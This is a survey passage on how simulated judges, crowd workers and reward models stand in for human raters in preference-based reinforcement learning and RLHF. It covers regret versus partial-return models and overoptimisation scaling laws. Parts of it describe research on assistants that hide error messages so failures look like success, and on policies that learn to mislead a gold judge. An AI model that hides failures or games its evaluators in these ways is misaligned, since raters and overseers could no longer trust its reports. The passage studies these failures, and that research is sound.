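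In Enduro, a racing game, the built-in reward counts cars passed. A policy that starts with random moves almost never passes one, so it has little to learn from. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car. Rewarding intermediate steps in this way is called reward shaping, and here it produced a better policy than training the same kind of learning algorithm on the built-in reward.

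On Qbert, by contrast, human labels worked less well than the oracle's. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour, and the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues think short clips of this game are confusing and hard to evaluate. The oracle avoids this difficulty because it uses the reward directly.

The evidence for any single task is weak because each human result comes from one training run, while the oracle's results are averages of five runs on the robots and three on the games. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs, so luck may have contributed to the results on Ant, Enduro and Qbert. One of the authors did the labelling for the Reacher and Cheetah robots because time was short. Progress on the Hopper robot was irregular because a contractor didn't follow the schedule.

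The scores also favour the oracle, because they all measure the built-in reward that it applies. In practice, human feedback is useful for tasks that have no such reward. The researchers taught the hopping robot to do backflips with 900 of their own comparisons, in less than an hour. That task had no oracle, so the human feedback could not be compared with one.

In a follow-up on nine Atari games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) again found synthetic labels more effective than human ones. They gave the policy recordings of expert play to start from and used the oracle as the judge in most of their experiments.

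### Labels from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, a form of table tennis, this sometimes produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. Its rallies repeated the same sequence of moves indefinitely.

The cause was distribution shift in the reward model, not human error, since the oracle was the judge in this test. All the labels came from clips recorded early in training, when the policy missed the ball in Pong far more often than it won a point. The reward model therefore learned that missing is bad but little about winning. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the reward model had no labels for, and maximising an incomplete reward led to odd behaviour. Fresh labels would have taught the reward model that an endless rally is worth less than a winning shot.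 Ibarz and colleagues likewise found that policies persistently exploited errors in the reward model only when its feedback was frozen.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels much further would save little. Conversations with an assistant cost far more, because each takes minutes rather than seconds.

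### Scripting an imperfect judge

Human contractors were inexpensive for a single run but impractical for research on the learning methods themselves, which needs many runs. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared two algorithms on four tasks with six judges, with ten runs for each combination, or 480 runs in total. A single run on its robot-arm tasks used up to 20,000 labels, which would take a person about 22 hours at four seconds each.

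They considered a perfect oracle unrealistic, so they built scripted judges, which they call teachers, with one human weakness each. All of them start from the built-in reward. If a clip has H steps with rewards r_1 to r_H, the teacher gives it the value

V = r_H + γ × r_(H−1) + γ² × r_(H−2) + …

and chooses between two clips by the Bradley-Terry formula, with β × V as the reward. The number β controls randomness. At 0 the teacher tosses a coin, at 1 it follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, and as β grows without limit it always picks the clip with the higher value. The number γ controls short-sightedness. At 1 all steps count equally, and below 1 the end of the clip counts most.

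| Teacher | Weakness | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | β unlimited, γ = 1 |
| Stoc | Chooses partly at random, mostly when the clips are close | β = 1 |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | γ = 0.9 |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if both clips are poor | Both totals below a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the clips are similar | Totals differ by less than a threshold |
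| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer, however clear the case | 10% of answers reversed |

With γ at 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight. The threshold for skipping and for ties is a tenth of what the current policy earns on average in a clip of that length. If the policy earns 400 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip is worth 20 points on average and the threshold is 2. At 800 points, the threshold is 4. These two teachers therefore apply a higher threshold as the policy improves, although the underlying reward stays fixed.

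Both algorithms learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, which never give wrong answers, but often did poorly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers, which sometimes do. On the hardest walking task, with a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal produced better policies than the Oracle. This is probably because the Oracle must name a winner even when two clips are almost the same, so the reward model treats a trivial difference as a real one. Lee and colleagues plot the results for the Myopic teacher but draw no conclusion from them.

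They also tried to correct for wrong answers by training on softened labels, which give the rejected clip a 5% chance of being the better one. This is close to the error assumption that Christiano and colleagues made in 2017. The softened labels made hardly any difference on a two-legged walking robot with the Mistake teacher, which is wrong in 10% of cases, twice the minimum rate assumed in 2017.

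A judge who declines to answer does less harm than one who guesses, which supports offering people "tie" and "can't tell" buttons. But Lee and colleagues set the error rates and thresholds by hand and did not check them against people. Their simulated teachers also have one weakness at a time, while a tired contractor may be careless and short-sighted at once. Trying a method on all six teachers is a useful stress test, but it does not predict how the method will do with a particular group of people.

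Researchers still use scripted judges. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes scripted users who score a robot's movement on three features and differ in how much weight they give each. It adds B-Pref's mistakes to their answers to make the users more like real people. The users can disagree with each other, which a single built-in reward cannot represent, but the designers still choose what they can disagree about.

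### Scripted labels and crowd labels

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, replaced the scripted judge with about 100 paid workers who had no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. The workers compared clips from stored recordings of robots, games and simulated driving. A reward model fitted to their choices scored the recordings, and a policy learned from the scored recordings alone, without taking new actions. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with labels computed from the built-in reward.

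The table shows game scores and, for driving, the share of successful trips. All are averages of three runs.

| Task | Scripted labels | Crowd labels | Built-in reward used directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 62.4 | 64.5 | 78.2 |
| Breakout | 3.0 | 33.5 | 79.9 |
| Enduro | 189.5 | 191.5 | 196.9 |
| Pong | 18.5 | 18.6 | 14.5 |
| Qbert | 8,171 | 11,302 | 11,013 |
| Driving on a straight road | 55% | 62% | 71% |
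| Turning left at a junction | 52% | 70% | 53% |
| Driving among aggressive cars | 81% | 80% | 85% |

Crowd labels gave better results on all five games, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The improvement is clearest in Breakout and the left turn. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that a simple reward formula leaves out. In one left turn they illustrate, the policy trained on crowd labels waits behind a stopped car, while the policy trained on the built-in reward drives into it. The researchers had adjusted that reward's eight components several times.

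The crowd workers had no trouble judging Qbert, the game that Christiano and colleagues' contractors had failed to judge well in 2017. The workers had five examples with detailed explanations to learn from, and their clips showed a partly trained player. The contractors had to judge a beginner's moves, which are harder to understand.

Neither scripted nor crowd labels were clearly better on the robot tasks. Yuan and colleagues used three learning algorithms and two reward model designs on three groups of tasks, which gives 18 pairs of average scores. Scripted labels gave the higher score in 11 pairs and crowd labels in seven. With the most reliable algorithm, scripted labels gave higher scores in all six pairs, but by only 0.4 to 4.1 points on a scale where an expert policy scores 100. The design of the reward model could matter more than the source of the labels. With one algorithm on the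 running and hopping robots, scripted labels gave a score of 74.8 and crowd labels 51.9 when the reward model was a simple network, but 63.3 and 71.8 when it was a more elaborate one.

Two features of the study make crowd labels look more like scripted ones than they might elsewhere. First, the researchers gave the workers some pairs that experts had already labelled and discarded labels that fell below a set accuracy. In a trial on the left turn, the worked examples and this filter together raised agreement with the experts to 98%. The filter removes careless labels, but also any honest disagreement with the experts. Second, the policies learned from stored recordings with algorithms that keep them close to the recorded behaviour, so they had little opportunity to exploit errors in either kind of label.

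*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a newer comparison of this type, reports similar results on seven sets of stored robot recordings, with five runs for each. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. Most of the gap came from one set of recordings of a walking robot, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Without that set, the averages would be 73.7 and 72.9. Four people with no robotics background labelled the robot-arm tasks, where scripted and human labels gave almost identical results.

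### A stand-in for a live trainer

Another way to save human effort is to train a judge on a person's early feedback. In *Human-guided Robot Behavior Learning*, Zhan, Tao and Cao (2020) trained a network on a small number of human comparisons and then used it in place of the person to label further clips. The table gives the final reward on four simulated robots. The headings give the number of clips labelled before training began, and each judge labelled more as training went on.

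| Robot | Oracle (175) | People (175) | People (345) | Stand-in (175) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 140 | 107 | 140 | 131 |
| Hopper | 4,063 | 1,462 | 2,758 | 4,124 |
| Cheetah | 5,514 | 1,158 | 2,712 | 8,238 |
| Ant | 617 | −128 | 292 | 878 |

People did worse than the oracle even on Ant, where they had beaten it in 2017. With almost twice as many initial labels, they caught up only on Swimmer. More surprisingly, on every robot the stand-in beat the people it had learned from. Zhan and colleagues think human mistakes held back the policies trained on 175 initial labels, and a network that has learned the general pattern of someone's choices may not repeat their occasional mistakes. The comparison is rough because the judges labeled different numbers of clips during training, and the human results average three runs while the others average six. The researchers also checked the stand-in's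 accuracy against the oracle, not against people.

In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), fifty adults watched a policy learn a bowling game and two maze games, one about finding a treasure and the other about catching a fleeing opponent. They rated its performance continuously by moving a mouse over a scale. The system shifted these scores back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and added them to the game's own reward. A network also learned to predict the trainer's score from the policy's observations and actions. After ten minutes the trainer stopped, and the network supplied the scores for another ten minutes.

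In the maze games, the success rate was up to 30% higher than with the same learning algorithm and no trainer. But the researchers checked the network only on its predictions for new examples. No trainer continued for the second ten minutes, so the results don't show how much worse the network was than the person it replaced.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the recordings and found a weakness in the network's training, which relied on a trainer always giving the same behaviour the same score. Trainers often scored nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. Ji and Chen attribute this to rising expectations. A trainer is pleased to see a beginner explore the maze, but later wants it to head for the treasure. Lapses of attention would produce similar inconsistencies, and the two causes cannot be told apart from the recordings.

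They solved this by using the scores only for comparisons over short periods. Within each window of ten scores, about five seconds, they compared every pair and counted small differences as ties. A stand-in trained on these comparisons outperformed the original in all three games when it learned from the 15 trainers who had done best on tests of skills such as mental rotation and reaction speed. When it learned from all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than the original in the treasure game.

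Ji and Chen then had the 50 stand-ins vote on each pair of clips and trained a new reward model on the share of votes. In both maze games, the new model produced better policies than a hand-written reward for exploring and approaching the target. Zhang and colleagues had treated that hand-written reward as an upper limit on what human feedback could achieve. Voting suits these games because all the trainers wanted the same outcome and differed mainly in how well they judged progress towards it. If they had wanted different things, the vote would have favoured the majority. Training a single stand-in on everyone's comparisons worked less well in the maze games, where trainers often gave conflicting judgements of similar behaviour.

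## How well the standard preference model fits people's choices

In the robot and game experiments, researchers programmed the scripted judges to choose between clips by a formula. People have no such formula, and a reward model based on the wrong formula will infer the wrong preferences from their choices even when they make no mistakes.

### Partial return and regret

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a difference between two values into a probability, but it leaves open what people value in a clip. Christiano and colleagues used the clip's partial return, which is the total reward collected while it runs, and most later work has done the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V be the most reward that anyone could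 still collect from a given position before the task ends. If every action has a predictable result, then

regret = V(start) − [reward in the clip + V(end)]

The bracket holds the best total still possible after the clip. A perfect clip therefore has a regret of 0, and every mistake raises it. People who follow this model tend to choose the clip with the lower regret:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret_A − regret_B))

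The models make different predictions in a simple example adapted from Knox and colleagues. A robot has to reach a goal on a grid and loses 1 point with every step. Both clips last two steps and start five steps from the goal, so V(start) is −5.

| | Clip A: two steps towards the goal | Clip B: two steps away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| V(end) | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

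People who compare partial returns will choose each clip half the time, while people who compare regrets will choose clip A 98% of the time. The two predictions also differ in any task where the reward comes mainly at the end, such as chess or football, because most short clips contain no reward. Regret would also explain why contractors judging the racing game Enduro favoured progress towards passing a car, even when the policy had not yet passed one.

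The models also differ when luck affects the outcome. A clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning has a high partial return. The full version of regret compares each action with the best one available before the outcome was known, so buying the ticket counts as a mistake. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the question.

### What partial return cannot reveal

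Partial return has a mathematical weakness that would remain even if people followed it exactly. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step changes the totals of two equally long clips equally, so the predicted choices stay the same, but the best behaviour may change completely. If each step on the grid earned 1 point instead of losing 1, the best policy would be to keep moving forever and avoid the goal. However many choices people made between equally long clips, the data would fit both reward functions equally well.

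Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model does not have this problem. If people choose according to that model, fitting it to unlimited choices recovers a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Researchers who use partial return often avoid the problem by making every run of a task equally long, as Christiano and colleagues did.

Another weakness arises when the judge never errs, as with the oracle in the robot and game experiments. Suppose a robot can either stay safe for 0 points or take a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. An error-free judge who compares partial returns will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the rankings don't show whether the robot should gamble. A judge who sometimes errs provides more information, because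 errors become rarer as the difference between the clips' returns grows.

### Choices in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested which model people follow by recruiting Mechanical Turk workers for a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move lost 1 or 2 points depending on the road, coins added a point, and roadblocks subtracted one. The workers learned these amounts from instructions that gave them in dollars, and drove the van themselves. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

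Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did, though both were weak predictors. On the loss used to fit reward models, where lower is better, a coin toss scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses are equivalent to giving the person's actual choice a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. The game put regret at a disadvantage, because the regret model assumes that people recognise the best behaviour, and the researchers had designed the grid to make bad moves obvious but the best moves hard to work out. Even so, when the difference in partial return was the same across pairs, people tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more, which partial return cannot explain.

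The researchers then split the choices into training sets and fitted a reward function to each set under both models. With about 180 choices or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90 choices, the regret model did so more often. Knox and colleagues had also collected extra pairs, in which one clip reached the end of the task early, purely to improve the partial return model's results. Without these pairs, that model produced policies that drove worse than choosing moves at random.

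The regret model still assumes that people know the best continuation of a clip. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) replaces V(end) with the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow, and calls the sum of this estimate and the clip's reward the bootstrapped return. This is meant to separate people's goals from their beliefs, since someone may choose a clip because they like what happens in it or because they wrongly expect it to lead to a good outcome.

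### Changing the raters instead of the formula

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, approached the mismatch from the other side. They kept the formula and tried to change how people choose. Using the same delivery game, they randomly assigned people to a group steered towards partial return, a group steered towards regret, or a control group. They tested three interventions:

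1. The screen showed the partial return or the regret of each clip. This is impractical outside an experiment, because it requires the very reward function that training is supposed to discover.
2. People learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised choosing by it with feedback, and then had to use it.
3. Only the question changed. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups had to say which path had "better immediate outcomes" (partial return) or reflected "better decision-making" (regret).

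In a follow-up, people trained in the delivery game and then made their choices in a spaceship game with different rewards. The table shows how many choices matched the target rule when a program applied it without error. The first intervention had about 40 people per group, and the others had nine or ten.

| Intervention | Target rule | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
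| Quantity shown on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Different question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Different question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Choices in every control group matched regret more closely than partial return, which supports the earlier finding and left less room to improve the match with regret. Training in regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return, and felt less able to calculate the quantity they had been taught. Changing the question had a clear effect only for partial return.

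The results from the small groups are less certain than their significance tests suggest. The tests treat each group's choices, up to 500, as independent observations, but each person made about 50 of them. The researchers also discarded data from 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment because they failed comprehension or attention checks.

Choices that agreed more closely with a formula usually produced a better reward function. But although people trained in partial return followed it well, fitting partial return to their choices often failed to produce good driving. The likely cause is the weakness described above, since too few of the clips showed the van reaching its destination early. The results improved when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 pairs with such clips, labelled using the formula.

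Raters trained to suit an algorithm may stop expressing what they want. People rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Those trained in regret averaged 6.3, while those trained in partial return averaged only 4.2, so the second group was applying a rule it only partly accepted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave people's values alone and change only how people turn those values into choices. This is a good defence within the game, where the researchers had taught everyone the values and could check the learned reward against them, but developers of a real assistant have nothing to check the learned reward against.

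*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives a reason to take the objection seriously. It accepts that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. On open-ended or value-laden questions, though, they may have no settled preference, and the framing can affect their answers. The wording of a question would then help create the preference the question is supposed to measure. But no wording is neutral, so developers can choose only how deliberately they steer people. Christiano and colleagues also steered their contractors, by giving them a written guide for each task.

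### Feedback that depends on the learner's progress

Partial return and regret both give a clip the same value no matter when a person sees it, but people's standards change as they score behaviour during training. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The workers scored every step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). Each worker learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly in the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. The table shows the scores for the first step of that round.

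| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: straight across the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright: the roundabout route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was identical, so the difference came from what the workers knew about the dog's ability. They rewarded the step when it improved on bad behaviour and punished it otherwise. This supports Ji and Chen's suggestion that trainers in the maze games scored similar behaviour differently over time because their expectations rose.

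MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an advantage:

advantage = value of the action − value of what the learner usually does

Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The middle one has an advantage of +1 for a learner that usually takes the worst action and −1 for a learner that usually takes the best. The formula correctly predicts the change of sign, but it also predicts a score of about 0 for a dog that had been alright and stayed alright, and that dog's mean score was −18.3. Perhaps people also compare behaviour with the best possible behaviour, as the regret model assumes.

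Trainers praise a good action less once the learner performs it reliably, so an algorithm that treats these scores as fixed rewards can wrongly rate the action as worse. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a robot unlearn a behaviour in this way under an earlier method. They taught the robot five behaviours with their own method, COACH, which treats each score as an advantage and uses it directly to make the action more or less likely. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the point beyond human feedback to any training signal that measures behaviour against the learner's current ability.

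Comparisons avoid much of this problem. If two clips start from the same position, the learner's usual performance counts equally against both, so it cancels out. None of the scripted judges in B-Pref changes its ranking of two clips as the policy improves.

### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater may also not know what happened, because an assistant that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who form beliefs about the hidden part and base their choices on the average value those beliefs imply.

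In the paper's main example, an assistant has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. If the second installation fails, an error appears in the log unless the assistant has used a command that discards error messages. A log that doesn't mention the second installation could mean that it failed and the error message was discarded, or that the assistant never attempted it.

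Some invented numbers show how this misleads training. Say that skipping the installation is worth 0, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5, because the user will discover it later. The rater thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log hides a failure, and so values it at

0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1

The rater values the hidden failure at −1 and the visible one at −4, and so picks the hidden failure about 95% of the time. Standard RLHF therefore scores hiding the error 3 points higher than showing it, when hiding it is actually 1 point worse. The rater would prefer the visible failure only if they were more than 80% sure that a log that shows no error hid a failure.

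Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy scores well by making its work look better than it is. Raters who are too suspicious cause the opposite fault, overjustification. If they assume an empty log means the assistant did nothing, it learns to produce long logs that they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, any policy that standard RLHF wrongly ranks above the best one has at least one of these faults.

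The proposed remedy is to include the rater's beliefs in the preference model. The algorithm then searches for values that would explain the choices of someone with those beliefs. In the example, it would attribute the preference for a silent log to the rater's belief that the assistant had probably not tried, and would learn that skipping is better than failing.

Lang and colleagues tested this on four artificial cases. Standard learning never found the best policy, while learning that included the beliefs found it in three cases, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the choices did not contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant discards errors, so comparing logs cannot show that discarding them is bad.

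Human raters have approved of behavior they misperceived. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved of it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. An algorithm given information about the raters' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping instead of to the hand's actual position.

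Lang and Forré think it is unrealistic to assume that people assign probabilities to every possible course of events, so they model beliefs about a few features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. A rater who misses some flaws can still provide enough information if they notice others and the algorithm has information about which ones they notice. If they never notice any, a reward function that favours security flaws fits their feedback as well as one that penalises them.

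Lang and Forré suggest building such a belief model from two versions of a language model, one representing what the assistant did and the other what the rater understood. The second could be a model prompted to think like a typical evaluator, a specially trained model, or an earlier, less capable version of the first. Developers would fit the values to the rater's understanding and then apply them to what really happened. They have not tested the proposal, which depends on accurately predicting a rater's blind spots.

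### Testing a method on judges that obey its assumption

The simulated rater in Lang and colleagues' four cases behaved exactly as the new method assumed. Knox and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 random versions of the delivery game, where each preference model learned from choices it had generated itself. Such tests can expose a faulty method, since one that fails with ideal raters is unlikely to work with real ones, but passing them shows only that a method works if its assumption about raters is true.

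B-Pref makes the test harder by adding random mistakes to the simulated judge, but it still assumes that people judge by partial return. A person who judges by regret departs from partial return in the same direction every time, so the errors don't cancel out. Collecting more labels then makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

However, a wrong assumption is not always harmful. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training experiment, the partial return model learned good reward functions from the choices of people trained in regret, though it often failed with people trained in partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) offers a possible explanation. Fitting partial return to choices based on regret produces a score for how close each action comes to the best one available, and a policy can do well by choosing the highest-scoring actions.

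The choice between the two models has made little difference for chat assistants so far, because most training treats an answer as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the choice to matter more when assistants learn from longer tasks.

Developers can run a first check without human raters by generating labels with a different preference model, much as cross-simulator evaluation tests a dialogue policy on a simulator it wasn't trained on. This check misses any aspect of people's choices that neither model describes, so developers also need some labels from people, though not necessarily many. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which calls the field's reliance on simulated feedback alarming, reports an experiment in which eight people rated a fixed set of clips. Policies trained with the paper's method on these ratings did almost as well as policies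 trained on simulated ones.

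## Language models and reward models as stand-in judges

The scripted judges in robot tasks and games compute their choices from a built-in reward. A written answer has no such reward, so researchers who want a cheap judge of text either prompt a general language model to compare two answers or have a trained reward model score them.

### A simulated pool of crowd-workers

In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues used language models to imitate paid crowd-workers, so researchers could compare training methods without paying people for every trial. All the methods started from the same small model, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA trained on 10,000 examples to follow instructions. This model wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 further instructions, and a judge chose the better answer in each pair.

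The human judges were 16 Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers had picked them from 34 candidates because they agreed with an author's own choices more than 70% of the time. The simulated judges had two features that made them similarly unreliable:

1. There were 13 of them. Dubois and colleagues made them by prompting several OpenAI models in different ways, so that they would disagree with each other as workers do.
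2. A program reversed 25% of their choices at random, to imitate the inconsistency of a single worker.

The researchers left out the random reversals when the simulated judges evaluated finished models. An experiment cost $70 with simulated judges and $3,150 with people, which is 45 times as much.

Dubois and colleagues compared judgements with the majority vote of three workers. Before the reversals, the simulated judges matched the vote 65% of the time, and another worker matched it 66% of the time. Reversing a quarter of the simulated judgements lowers their expected agreement to 0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35% = 57.5%, but does not favour any kind of answer.

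The more important test was whether simulation ranked training methods in the same order as human feedback. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. In the first column, simulated judges supplied the training labels and evaluated the results, while in the second, people did both.

| Training method | Simulated judges | People |
|---|---|---|
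| Reinforcement learning against a reward model | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| No further training, but a reward model picks the best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Retraining on answers picked in this way | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| More example answers, no comparisons | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Retraining on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Across ten systems, the rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. This overstates the evidence about training, because four of the ten were existing models, such as GPT-4, that the researchers only evaluated. The correlation for the six in the table is 0.94, and only four of those learned from comparisons. Those four ranked in the same order in simulation and with people, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24. The gain from reinforcement learning was also similar, at 10.1 points in simulation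 and 10.8 with people. However, the suitable range for the distance penalty differed, so researchers would have to retune it for human labels.

### Why one consistent judge hid overoptimisation

GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the workers at least as often as the pool of 13 did, and it was simpler to use. To test whether the single prompt would have been enough, Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on labels from each source and optimised against them for increasing lengths of time.

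With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell, which is the usual pattern of overoptimisation. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern, but with GPT-4 as the only judge, the win rate kept rising. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that picking the best of 1,024 answers works much better than reinforcement learning, while human judgements supported the opposite conclusion.

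Dubois and colleagues think that when judges contradict each other, the reward model is more likely to reward features that the chosen answers merely happened to share, and a policy can exploit these errors. To measure inconsistency, they compared single judgements with the majority of three others from the same source. People differed from the majority 35% of the time, the noisy pool 43% and GPT-4 10%. Further tests showed that the random reversals contributed most to reproducing overoptimisation.

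The same noise made the simulator's labels poor training data. When people evaluated models trained in simulation, the one trained on the noisy pool's labels won 43% of the time, no better than the starting model's 44%. The model trained on GPT-4's consistent labels won 50% of the time, and one trained on human labels won 55%. A simulator that reproduces people's errors is useful for choosing a training method, but developers who want to use the resulting assistant need cleaner labels.

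### A gold reward model in place of people

Each human evaluation in AlpacaFarm cost $242, so tracing in detail how quality rises and falls during training would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by treating a reward model's score as the real quality of an answer. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons. The researchers used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

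They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the RLHF penalty usually uses. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers. The curves are simplest as functions of its square root, d = √KL.

The simpler of their two methods is best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The distance then depends only on n:

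d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

The average gold score, with the starting policy at 0, followed the curve

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where α describes the initial gain and β the damage from overoptimisation. The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2.

| Distance d | Answers to choose from (n) | Gold score |
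|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

In this example, choosing from six answers provides three quarters of the possible gain, and choosing from 22,000 is no better. The proxy's score would keep rising throughout, so it would not reveal the problem. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

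For reinforcement learning, the curve was

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is a score of 1.36 at d = 2.7, and the score returns to 0 at d = 7.4. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for a similar improvement, so equal distances do not mean equal amounts of optimisation between the two methods. Using GPT-4's judgements as the ground truth, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same form of curve also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

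Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons generally raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance.

The policies overoptimised even though the gold model's labels were consistent, so inconsistent labels are only one possible cause of overoptimisation. Here the proxies were at most half the size of the gold model and could only approximate it.

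Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL. Developers should therefore let the policy move further when they have more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by just 1.4. The formula fitted the experiments well, even when random errors reversed a third of the labels, although log M without the square root often fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it on human preferences.

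### What a gold judge leaves out

One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows how a gold score can differ from human judgement. The question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it picked a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. This drop in gold score is overoptimisation as the experiment defines it. But among 30,000, the proxy picked a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, which makes it a better answer than the sponge by the experiment's standard.

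A strong enough policy can exploit such errors on a large scale. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a capable language model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. When the smaller judges gave a score immediately, policies overoptimised in the familiar way. When they reasoned first, the policies earned very high gold scores, which alone would have made the training look like a success. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to mislead the gold judge. The same kind of answer also scored well on a public benchmark that used a different model as judge.

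Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people actually want as the main limitation of their method. A gold model's preferences are also fixed, whereas human judges can disagree with one another and can raise their standards as the policy improves, as the dog trainers did. The curves show how optimisation exploits the errors in a poor copy of a judge, but real people's ratings could peak sooner.

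### Training on AI labels instead of human labels

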